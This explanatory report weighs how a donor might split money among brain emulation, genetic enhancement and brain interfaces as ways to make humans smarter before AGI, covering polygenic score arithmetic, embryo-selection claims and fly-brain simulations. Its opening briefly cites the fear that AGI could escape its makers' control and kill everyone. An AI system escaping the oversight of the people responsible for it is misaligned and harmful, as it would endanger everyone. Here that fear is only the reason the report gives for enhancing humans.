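# Dividing philanthropic money between brain emulation, genetic enhancement and brain interfaces

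## The three routes and the decision a donor faces

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some people who expect AGI fear that a system more capable than its makers will escape their control and kill everyone. One response is to work on alignment, the problem of giving such a system goals that humans can live with. Another is to campaign for laws and treaties. A third, much less common, is a human-first plan, which aims to make human minds more capable before anyone builds AI that surpasses them. Its supporters mostly discuss three technologies: running a scanned brain on a computer, raising intelligence through genes, and connecting brains to electronics. A donor who likes the plan has to decide whether to fund any of them and, if so, how to divide the money.

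The plan starts from pessimism about today's researchers. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes alignment as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what current researchers could manage on the first critical try. If a failed attempt kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT and spent about a decade on alignment research, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that people who merely want to build a powerful AI can fail and try again many times, while people who want a safe one must get it right by theory and foresight. Extra brainpower should therefore help the second group more.

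Smarter people might also lower the risk without solving alignment, by designing better treaties and institutions. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, the public would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same cures. One objection is that some of those geniuses would build AGI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a valid argument but still expects the net effect to be good.

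### Where the idea came from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an early and compact version of this argument in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). Dai argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which nobody has a realistic chance of building a friendly superintelligence. Humans seem barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one, Dai reasoned, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the two thresholds were the same. Dai instead proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay AI until they grew up. Dai also listed drugs or surgery for adults, and brain emulation, as options.

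One commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates, so ordinary humans might eventually build safe AI. Dai replied that "eventually" is too late if dangerous AI is possible within a century. Dai added that safe AI is at least as hard to build as dangerous AI, whereas the difficulty of making smarter humans is not logically tied to the difficulty of building either. Smarter humans might therefore arrive before dangerous AI even if safe AI would not.

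Yudkowsky then held the opposite view. In a passage that Dai quoted, he compared enhancing humans to inflating a bird until it is the size of a 747, and argued that if AGI is easier to build, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. He now presents human enhancement as a main way out, provided that somebody first delays AGI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarises the book's five paths to superintelligence. According to this summary, biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself, while brain-computer interfaces probably would not produce superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation that September, Bostrom wrote that enhancing human biology first was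 perhaps the most attractive path. He did not think it would let people keep up with machines. He thought smarter computer scientists would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, but that a more competent generation would be in charge when it arrived.

Bostrom was less enthusiastic about emulation. One reason was that partial success in copying the brain could show AI developers some of its methods long before anyone could emulate a person, an unwanted effect of research called a spillover. He also argued that emulation would leave humanity with two dangerous transitions to survive, first to emulated minds and then to more powerful artificial ones. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that the second transition would be much safer if fast, carefully chosen emulated researchers managed it, though only if funders could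 speed up emulation without also speeding up brain-inspired AI.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Its organisers hope that enhancement will help humans "keep pace with AI", which Bostrom thought it could not do. A donor can support enhancement without settling that dispute, since a smarter generation might handle the arrival of AGI better even if it could never compete with AGI.

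### How much smarter

Most of these writers want strong amplification, which means making many people at least as able as the rarest geniuses. A gain of a few IQ points across a population would be welcome but would fall short of that goal. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the mean.

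A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve all the way out, each further step is much rarer than the one before:

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | People at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
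| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | about 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |

The target, an IQ of 205, is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that probably nobody alive has reached. No test can measure an IQ that high, so the figure is best read as a measure of rarity. Benson-Tilsen chose it in the belief that navigating AGI will take philosophical work that the present population couldn't do in the decades available, and stopped at seven because bigger changes to how humans develop carry more risk. Whether seven is enough, or more than enough, is a guess. Dai's less demanding proposal aimed for many more people with an IQ of 180, about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, a level that a few hundred living people should reach.

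In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, an adviser to that round, defines strong amplification more loosely as "enabling people to be geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose". IQ remains the working metric because researchers can measure it, though wisdom, judgement and sanity matter too.

### The three routes

Emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain so that it thinks as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the causes inside. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. To make an emulation, technicians would preserve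 a brain chemically, slice it, image the slices finely enough to see single synapses (the junctions between neurons), trace the wiring with software, and run the network using equations for how neurons behave. The scan destroys the brain. Operators could copy the resulting mind and, with enough hardware, speed it up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. According to that memo, the main unsolved step is learning the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. An emulation without those rules might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories. The rules are hard to find because the methods that resolve single synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse twice.

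Genetic enhancement means raising intelligence by choosing or changing genes, usually in embryos or in the cells that make them. Geneticists compare the genomes and measured abilities of large numbers of people, find the variants that go with higher scores, and add up their small effects. A laboratory would then produce a cell carrying many of the favourable variants, by editing, repeated rounds of selection or assembling chosen chromosomes, and parents would have a child from it. The child would be very able but could not consent, and would need 15 to 25 years to become a working researcher, according to estimates exchanged in the discussion under *New cause area* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026). The hardest remaining step is giving the cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that determine which genes are active. A healthy embryo needs the particular pattern of marks carried by sperm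 and eggs, which biologists cannot yet reliably reproduce in a cell grown in a dish. Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait for a childhood, but many genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations.

A brain interface is a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals to it, or both. Surgeons would implant electrodes in a consenting adult, so the augmented person could start work without having to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a link to a computer would do much for creative thought, because nobody knows how to write code whose output a brain could use in its thinking. Links between brain tissues look more promising: extra wiring between regions of one brain, a link between two people, or a link to neurons grown in a vat. The main obstacle is scale. Present implants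 provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while Benson-Tilsen guesses that extra wiring within one brain would need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Nobody has shown that even a million safe connections would make a person think better.

Genetic enhancement requires less understanding of the brain than the other two routes. Geneticists can find which variants are associated with high ability without knowing what makes a brain clever. Interface designers have to know what extra connections would do, or rely on neurons to adapt to them. Emulation researchers must first reproduce a whole working mind and then find ways to improve it.

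### Four quantities

For each route, a donor needs estimates of four things. The first is the chance that it works at all, *p*. The second is its lead time, *L*, the years between funding the route and having enhanced minds at work, which for genetics includes a childhood. Next comes the benefit if it arrives in time, *B*, which can be expressed as the cut in the probability of catastrophe. A rough value for the route is then

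*V* = *p* × *S*(*L*) × *B*

where *S*(*L*) is the probability that AGI has still not arrived after *L* years. That probability comes from the donor's AI timeline, a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. A pause, meaning a halt or strong slowdown in frontier AI development, would raise *S*(*L*), most of all for slow routes.

The last quantity is how much the next dollar changes the other three. Economists call the good that dollar does, given what everyone else already spends, its marginal return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route has a 50% chance of working and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points if it did, and that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving between 40 and 50 years from now. A grant programme that delivers the technology in year 40 instead of year 50 would then cut the risk by 0.5 × 0.05 × 40, or one percentage point. Benson-Tilsen's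 guess for a ten-year speed-up is also about a point. Dividing that point by the programme's cost gives its average return, which approximates the marginal return if each dollar speeds up the technology about as much as the last.

The formula crudely treats arrival as yes or no, but a handful of enhanced twenty-year-olds one year before AGI would be worth far less than thousands with a decade to work. *B* can also be negative if a route's main product is spillover into AI.

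A route can be promising and still be a poor use of additional money. Benson-Tilsen finds brain interfaces interesting but does not know how to accelerate them, partly because the company Neuralink is already following a good commercial path. In *SRG 4*, part of an older online reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant had already proposed investigating how efficiently money speeds up biological enhancement.

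People who accept this framing still reach four different answers. Some would back genetics, as Benson-Tilsen does, mainly because they think *p* is highest where engineers can copy nature's work. Others would back brain technology, because interfaces don't require waiting for children to grow up and emulation promises an unusually large *B*. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that copied human minds could supervise AI far more cheaply than biological people can, while keeping human values. A third group would spread the money because nobody knows these quantities well. Riccardo Zucco, replying to Benson-Tilsen's 2026 post, defended some spending on enhancement as a hedge within a larger portfolio, and a donor can apply the same reasoning among the routes. A fourth group would fund none of them, because they expect AGI to come before any of the three can deliver and think no plausible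 grant would change that. The 2026 emulation memo reaches this conclusion about emulation, and Zucco's first choice was to build safe AI and let it develop human enhancement afterwards.

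## The case for concentrating on genetic enhancement

The case for genetic enhancement rests on its requiring little understanding of the brain. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes methods that copy nature from methods that require researchers to work out for themselves what makes a mind better. Genetic enhancement copies nature, drawing on differences that already exist among billions of people. Researchers can use those differences to rank genomes without learning how to build a brain, and selection and editing need only a ranking.

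Emulation researchers would have to work out the improvements themselves, whereas Benson-Tilsen says links between brain tissues partly copy nature. But he writes "This is the way that will work" only about engineering the cells that become babies. His confidence doesn't come from a calculation, and he calls his own numerical comparison of the methods a "table of made-up numbers".

Benson-Tilsen sees several ways around Algernon's law, the expectation that evolution would already have supplied more intelligence if it were simply an improvement. Natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful variant, but a laboratory could select much more strongly. A brain that uses more energy was a handicap when food was scarce and is hardly one now. People may also value intelligence even where it doesn't increase their number of descendants.

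### From a chosen genome to a healthy child

Benson-Tilsen divides the work into four subtasks:

1. Know which genome would produce a very able person.
2. Make a cell with that genome.
3. Know which epigenetic state allows a cell to develop into a healthy child.
4. Put the cell into that state.

Benson-Tilsen considers the first problem solved well enough and the second probably not that hard. Technicians could edit many variants in stem cells growing in a dish. Alternatively, they could put cells through meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm and reshuffles a person's chromosomes, then read the resulting genomes, combine those with the highest scores and repeat. This amounts to many generations of breeding without any births. If biologists learn to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture, he expects this method to produce a genome far outside the natural range in a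 few months for very roughly $100,000. A third method, chromosome selection, would pick the best available copy of each chromosome and assemble the set in one cell.

Other people in the field are more cautious about editing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo screening, thinks editing many sites at once is years away, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company still testing whether it can safely repair disease-causing genes. An enhancement project would need hundreds of changes. It would have one advantage over a company that edits embryos directly, because its technicians could sequence large numbers of cultured cells and discard the failures.

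The last two subtasks are the bottleneck, as *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues. Some genes should be active only in the copy from the father and others only in the copy from the mother, and editing a cell's genes won't supply that pattern if it is missing. Mistakes are also hard to catch, because the full test of such a cell is whether it grows into a healthy person. Chromosome selection might avoid part of the problem by taking chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilised embryos, which already carry the correct pattern.

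Benson-Tilsen believes that the whole effort would take much less than a Manhattan Project. He has guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years, though the children would then have to grow up. His advice to fund the epigenetic work would still hold if that guess were badly wrong. Companies already compete to sell better genetic scores and will probably improve them without a donor's help. The epigenetic problem isn't wholly neglected either, since fertility firms that hope to grow eggs from body cells have some reason to study it. But they don't need to solve it for cells that have been through months of editing or selection, and a donor's money could make more difference there.

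### What ten standard deviations would buy

When geneticists add up the estimated effects of a person's variants, they call the total a polygenic score. The score in Benson-Tilsen's example explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ. Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so score and IQ correlate at about √0.12, or 0.35. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to one third. A person one standard deviation above average on the score should then be a third of a standard deviation above average in IQ, which is 5 points. If technicians push the score up by ten standard deviations, the expected gain is

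10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points.

Nobody has ever had an IQ ten standard deviations above average, but such a score does not require any new genes. Suppose 1,000 places in the genome affect IQ equally, and each person has two copies of each, every copy being favourable or unfavourable with equal probability. The average person has 1,000 favourable copies out of 2,000, and the standard deviation is about 22. Ten standard deviations means about 224 extra favourable copies, out of the 1,000 that the average person lacks. Chance would never produce that combination, though every variant in it is common.

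A gain of fifty points would still leave most of the children far short of Benson-Tilsen's target of 205. If their parents were average, the children would have an average IQ of 150, and raising that average to 205 would take 21 standard deviations of selection. However, their IQs would vary widely, because the score doesn't capture most of what affects IQ. If that remaining variation stayed as large as it is today and followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the children would exceed 160 and one in 60 would exceed 180, the level that Dai proposed. Only about one in 20,000 would reach 205, so producing a hundred such people would require about two million births. Better scores or parents with higher IQs would improve these odds considerably.

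### Prediction within families

The calculation assumes that the variants in the score cause higher intelligence, but in a study of unrelated people, some may only be correlated with it. Children of well-educated parents inherit their parents' genes and also grow up with their books, money and schools, so a variant that is merely common in such families can appear to raise ability. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the usual check, which is to compare siblings. They share parents and a home, but differ at random in which variants they inherit. The check matters especially for embryo selection because the embryos are siblings.

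The best genetic score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated people but only about 5% among siblings, according to an article from UC Davis. Emily Merchant, a scholar there, argues that much of the apparent genetic effect reflects childhood circumstances. The correlation, which is the square root of the variance explained, falls from 0.39 to 0.22, so ten standard deviations of selection would add 33 points instead of 58.

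Scores aimed at intelligence itself seem to lose much less of their predictive power among siblings. Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that Herasight's score explains 16% of the variance. A difference of one standard deviation in the score goes with a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in ability among unrelated people and 0.36 among siblings. Kirkegaard is an enthusiast for embryo selection and Herasight sells the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The sibling figure is slightly higher than the one third that Benson-Tilsen assumed, so his arithmetic holds on present evidence.

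The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more sceptical of the field. Gusev's essay *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* cites a survey of scores for 813 traits. The average score explained 1.6% of the variation, while a model using just age, sex and ancestry explained 7.5%. Herasight's score for intelligence does ten times better than that average, so the survey is weak evidence against that score, but it is better evidence against assuming that parents could select for any trait they like. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data.

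The number of points a given score is worth depends on how strongly a laboratory can select. Siblings show only half as much genetic variance as strangers, as Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, so the standard deviation of the score among one couple's embryos is about 0.71 of the population's. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean of its batch, so the gain on the score is 1.54 × 0.71, or 1.1 population standard deviations. The table applies the same reasoning to other methods. In it, the education score has an effect of 0.22, Herasight's has 0.36, and a newer score from the company Nucleus Genomics has 0.44.

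| Method | Gain on the score, in standard deviations | IQ points if the effect is 0.22 | IQ points if it is 0.36 | IQ points if it is 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 embryos | 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Best of 10 embryos | 1.1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Best of 1,000 embryos | 2.3 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Better chromosome of every pair, from both parents | 3.8 | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Repeated editing or selection | 10 | 33 | 54 | 66 |

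(The chromosome row treats all chromosomes as equally long and passed on whole, which makes it slightly too generous.)

Anomaly would like to see progress on growing eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, because couples could then choose among far more embryos. That would help parents, but choosing the best of a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of choosing the best of ten. The technique wouldn't reliably produce geniuses unless laboratories also used it to run repeated rounds of selection. Selecting individual chromosomes gives a larger gain than picking from a thousand embryos because laboratories don't have to take the bad parts of a genome along with the good.

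### The claim of 14 points

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, announced that its Vitruvian models could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. The announcement reached a wider public in November 2026 through reports such as InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026). Despite the wording, Nucleus scores the embryos a couple already has, without altering any DNA, and the couple picks one.

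The figure comes from a technical document that Nucleus published in September. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected advantage over an average embryo is about 7.2 points, and this is the relevant number because a couple who ignored the scores would, on average, get an average embryo. It is also consistent with the rest of the document. The model explains about 19% of the variation among siblings, which implies an effect of 0.44, and the table's method then gives about 7 points. Nucleus checked its predictions on about 40,000 adult siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but it hasn't followed any children whose parents used the service.

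The computational biologist Lior Pachter objected to another of Nucleus's figures, the 10.8-point gap between the best and worst of five embryos. According to InfoVaticana, Pachter said this figure assumes that people don't choose partners like themselves, which is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the paper behind the calculation. When similar people have children together, more of the genetic variation lies between families and less within them, so parents have less to choose from. An illustrative correlation of 0.2 between partners' scores would reduce all of Nucleus's gains by about a tenth. Pachter's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but the correlation would have to be much stronger to eliminate the gain.

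Researchers who assessed embryo scores as they would any other screening test estimated a smaller gain of "perhaps a few IQ points", with great uncertainty for any individual, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence did not yet justify offering polygenic screening to patients. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's self-regulator found that Nucleus's marketing overstated the accuracy of its predictions for IQ, height, eye colour and disease, as The Biotech Times reported in *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said that it would appeal. On IQ, the regulator objected that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would become the cleverest adult. That is compatible with a real average gain, because a score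 that explains 19% of the variation can raise the average even though it will usually fail to pick the cleverest of ten embryos.

A gain of 5 or 7 IQ points is not strong amplification, though it would matter if enough people had it. If a random tenth of the population gained 7.5 points (half a standard deviation), people with an IQ above 160 would become about seven times as common in that tenth and about 60% more common overall. Today's fertility industry could not handle anything close to a tenth of all births. Paying customers already support the companies that sell this service, so a donor who wants strong amplification has little reason to subsidise it.

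### Beyond the natural range

Choosing among sibling embryos produces children their parents could have had anyway, but a score ten standard deviations above average is outside that range. The 50-point estimate assumes that the two-hundredth extra variant helps as much as the first, which may not be true. Several variants might improve the same process, which can only improve so far, or variants that are harmless separately might do damage in combination.

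Rafe Kennedy raised this worry when donating to Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project, in a comment on Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. Kennedy expects both the predictors and the assumption that effects add up to fail if pushed too far, and a child could suffer as a result. Kennedy therefore thinks it wise to aim only slightly above the smartest people who have ever lived.

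Geneticists can test part of the assumption on people alive now. *Sibling similarity can reveal key insights into genetic architecture* presents a method that needs only trait measurements from siblings, not DNA. If someone is in the top 1% for a trait because of many small genetic effects, their siblings should on average be closer to the mean by a predictable amount. A different pattern would suggest that rare variants with large effects are involved. The test could show whether very clever people owe their ability to the same common variants that make up polygenic scores. But the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, so even if the assumption held there, the result would be only mildly reassuring about genomes unlike any that have existed.

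Another weakness of editing is that many of the variants in a score are markers that have no effect themselves but lie close to variants that do. Selecting an embryo usually captures both, because neighbouring DNA tends to be inherited together, but editing only the marker achieves nothing. A score that works well for choosing embryos could therefore be a poor guide to which variants to edit.

The careful approach would be to raise scores by three or four standard deviations, see how the children fare, and only then go further. Each step would take years, and there may not be enough time. A donor should therefore trust the first 20 points much more than the next 30. Benson-Tilsen suggests that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. Kennedy has heard that personality is harder to predict than intelligence and fits the additive model less well, and would at least want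 a check that a child isn't likely to be unusually cruel or domineering.

### Editing the brains of adults

Adult gene editing would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. It also avoids the epigenetic bottleneck, since nobody has to turn the edited cells into a baby. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless ranks it well below engineering embryos. An editor would have to reach cells throughout the brain, and many would never receive it. Editors also damage DNA. Technicians working in a dish can grow a whole batch from one clean cell, but in a living brain they would have to accept whatever happened in each neuron. If every edit had a one in a thousand chance of seriously harming the cell (an invented figure), about 39% of the edited cells would be seriously harmed after 500 edits.

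Even perfect editing would come too late to affect some periods of easy learning or to prevent damage that has already accumulated. This helps explain why Benson-Tilsen puts the ceiling at two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

That ceiling is less limiting than it seems, because an adult would add the gain to existing ability. A volunteer with an IQ of 160 who gained the full amount would reach 190 to 205, which is close to or at the target for strong amplification. Small early gains could also help the researchers themselves, which work on embryos can't do. But no experiment has yet raised an adult's IQ by this method. Researchers would have to solve both the delivery and damage problems before anyone could learn whether the ceiling is realistic, so for now adult editing is a much more speculative use of money than epigenetic research.

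### Whether more geniuses would mean more AGI builders

Benson-Tilsen accepts that some enhanced people would build AGI, and has compiled the arguments that this could make enhancement harmful on balance, several of which worry him. He separates today's large training runs, which mostly need money and chips, from more speculative research that might yield new kinds of AI. Speculative research depends on difficult ideas, so extra brainpower would speed it up greatly. It also needs little equipment, so governments would find it hard to detect or restrict. Alignment depends on ideas as well, but researchers have found it harder to understand and harder to divide among many people. Regulation depends largely on persuading the public and politicians, and greater intelligence may help less with that. If alignment research was already too slow to succeed before AGI was built, speeding everything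 up equally would only bring unaligned AGI sooner.

Benson-Tilsen's first reply is the reversal test, a form of argument he takes from Bostrom. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AGI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest. Benson-Tilsen concludes that raising it would probably help, though he admits that this is no proof. He also gives a decent counterargument. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them, so the present level might be the safest for now without any coincidence.

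His other main reply is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Healing a patient through surgery, for example, takes much more knowledge of anatomy and aftercare than just cutting the patient open. Safe AI likewise takes more understanding than dangerous AI, so extra brainpower should favour it. He seems right that safe AI requires more knowledge, but that doesn't settle which would be built first, because an easier project can succeed with a smaller boost in brainpower.

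Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AGI builders would choose to stop. Most leaders of AI companies don't want to die, and a smarter person can more easily take an abstract danger seriously. Researchers who now dismiss warnings from outsiders might find it harder to dismiss them from many people who were plainly more capable and better informed.

In a comment, Kennedy agrees that at some level of intelligence people would recognise the danger by themselves, but doubts that this level is just above von Neumann's. Kennedy guesses that von Neumann had more raw intelligence than the founders of the field of AI risk, but fears that he might have worked on making AI more powerful. This is a particular difficulty for the genetic plan, because concern for the children is a reason to stay close to the natural maximum, where the safety benefit is least certain. Kennedy adds that enhanced people would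 only have to judge arguments others have already made, not discover the problem themselves, and still expects the plan to halve the risk of catastrophe if it works and has enough time.

The limited evidence supports the doubt that enhanced people would work on AI safety. Several million living people probably have IQs above 145, and very few of them work on AI risk, although it has been in the news for years. One answer is that sound strategic judgement requires several uncommon traits, and that intelligence greatly increases what people with the other traits can do. If so, most enhanced people would do nothing for safety, and the plan would rely on a small minority. That could be enough for alignment, which Benson-Tilsen thinks ten geniuses in a basement might in principle solve. A small minority would be less useful for persuading the world to stop building AGI, because that involves a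 great many people.

The objection is therefore strongest against weak enhancement spread widely, because companies building AI can employ any number of moderately clever people, while alignment seems to need a few extraordinary ones. A donor who takes the objection seriously has a reason to prefer strong methods over cheaper embryo screening, and perhaps to stay interested in adult editing despite its problems. Existing alignment researchers could volunteer for adult editing, whereas nobody can decide in advance what a gifted child will want to do.

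## The case for concentrating on emulation or brain interfaces

Emulation and brain interfaces could both enhance people who are already adults, so their benefits would not have to wait for a child to grow up. This matters if AGI may arrive soon. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the chance that it doesn't arrive during a twenty-year childhood is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A technology that avoids that wait is then worth almost three times as much as an otherwise identical one that doesn't. At 10% a year, it is worth about eight times as much. The advantage disappears if the brain technology takes twenty years longer to develop, which is quite possible for both routes.

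As with adult gene editing, existing alignment researchers could volunteer for either procedure, and they would bring years of relevant work along.

In most other respects the two routes are very different investments. A working emulation would be extremely valuable, but the research might help AGI builders long before it produced one. Surgeons already implant brain interfaces, but it is unclear whether such a device could ever make anyone much smarter.

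### What copied minds could do

The hope for emulation is that an emulated person could be as powerful as some kinds of AGI, but would start with the values of a particular human whom others could vet beforehand.

Supporters imagine emulations supervising AI. A company that wants human judgement on what its AI systems are doing currently has to rely on people who read slowly and get tired. Copies of one trusted person could instead review every important decision, at closer to the AI's speed. The emulations might also make themselves smarter. Benson-Tilsen points out that a mind in a computer could inspect its own internal states, repeat a computation exactly and test a change on one version against another. This would be risky, because a mind that edits itself could accidentally damage its values, and a very powerful one could be corrupted by its power. Some people who worry about AGI would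 still prefer that risk to the risk from AGI.

Emulation could also have indirect benefits. Emulations would do many of the jobs for which companies want AGI, which might weaken the incentive to build it. A society that had to deal with fast digital criminals would also learn to police its large computers, which would help against dangerous AI. But other indirect effects weaken the case. Emulated workers would need rest and have a moral claim to decent treatment, so companies would still want machines that had no such needs or claims. Emulated workers would also make the economy grow faster, and some of the added wealth would fund AI research. Cruel people could run copies of a mind to torment them, which at least one critic considers reason enough to slow the technology down.

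Present hardware estimates conflict with the claim that emulations would be cheap supervisors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips for one mind. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That cost would have to fall 200-fold to 800-fold before an emulation could compete with a human expert paid $100 an hour. Running ten copies of an exceptional researcher continuously for a year would cost $1.8 billion to $7 billion, which a government or a large AI company could afford. Early emulation therefore looks more useful for adding a few brilliant minds than for supervising AI on a large scale.

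Participants in workshops that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, held in 2023 and 2024 raised the possibility of cheap, approximate emulations that might arrive sooner. One version would leave out the rules by which neurons change. Because it couldn't learn, it wouldn't help much with alignment and might be about as useful as existing language models.

Engineers could instead train the missing parts until the whole system performed well. That would probably make it more capable, but it would weaken the reason for trusting it, because the trained parts wouldn't come from a human brain. Training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be useful in the way a particular person is. So the case for emulation depends on fidelity, and versions that rely on trained parts lose some of it.

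### How close simulated animals come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and that including overlapping fields would probably bring the total to no more than 5,000. One donor could make a large difference in a field this small.

Brain emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The table shows how far this work has progressed in the animals that researchers study most. Most of its data come from the same 2025 survey.

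| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, down to single synapses | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, but people still checking the tracing in 2025 | Some eye movements, and swimming along with a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord | Feeding and grooming circuits |
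| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Little beyond tests of whether computers can handle the scale |

Most of the recent progress has been in the fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google had made with HHMI Janelia and other partners. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). *Nature* had published another map of a fly's entire nervous system in June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. These maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow a signal from the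 brain towards the muscles.

A model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu's team published in 2024 shows how much wiring alone can do. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain, positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. The team fitted only that constant, adjusting it until stimulating the simulated neurons that taste sugar made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum.

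The team then compared the model with experiments on real flies, including some in which researchers had silenced or activated particular neurons. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey that reports this figure, but the result itself appeared in *Nature* and is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. It applies to short reflexes, mainly feeding and grooming. The simulated neurons fire only when stimulated, and they never learn.

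In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, whose team includes Shiu, drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The company acknowledges several limits. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, while the virtual fly uses a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly those neurons affect speed and turning, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems calls the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

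It is therefore hard to tell from the video how much of the behaviour comes from the brain. Tuthill (2026) demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a roundworm's wiring to a fly's simulated body. The team trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk can only have come from the training. Shiu's 164 comparisons are better evidence than any video because they tested the model without a trained controller.

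The autumn's viral demonstrations are weaker still. After the male fly's map came out, enthusiasts used it to build programs that played the computer games Doom and Beat Saber and traded cryptocurrency. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined those with public code, found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

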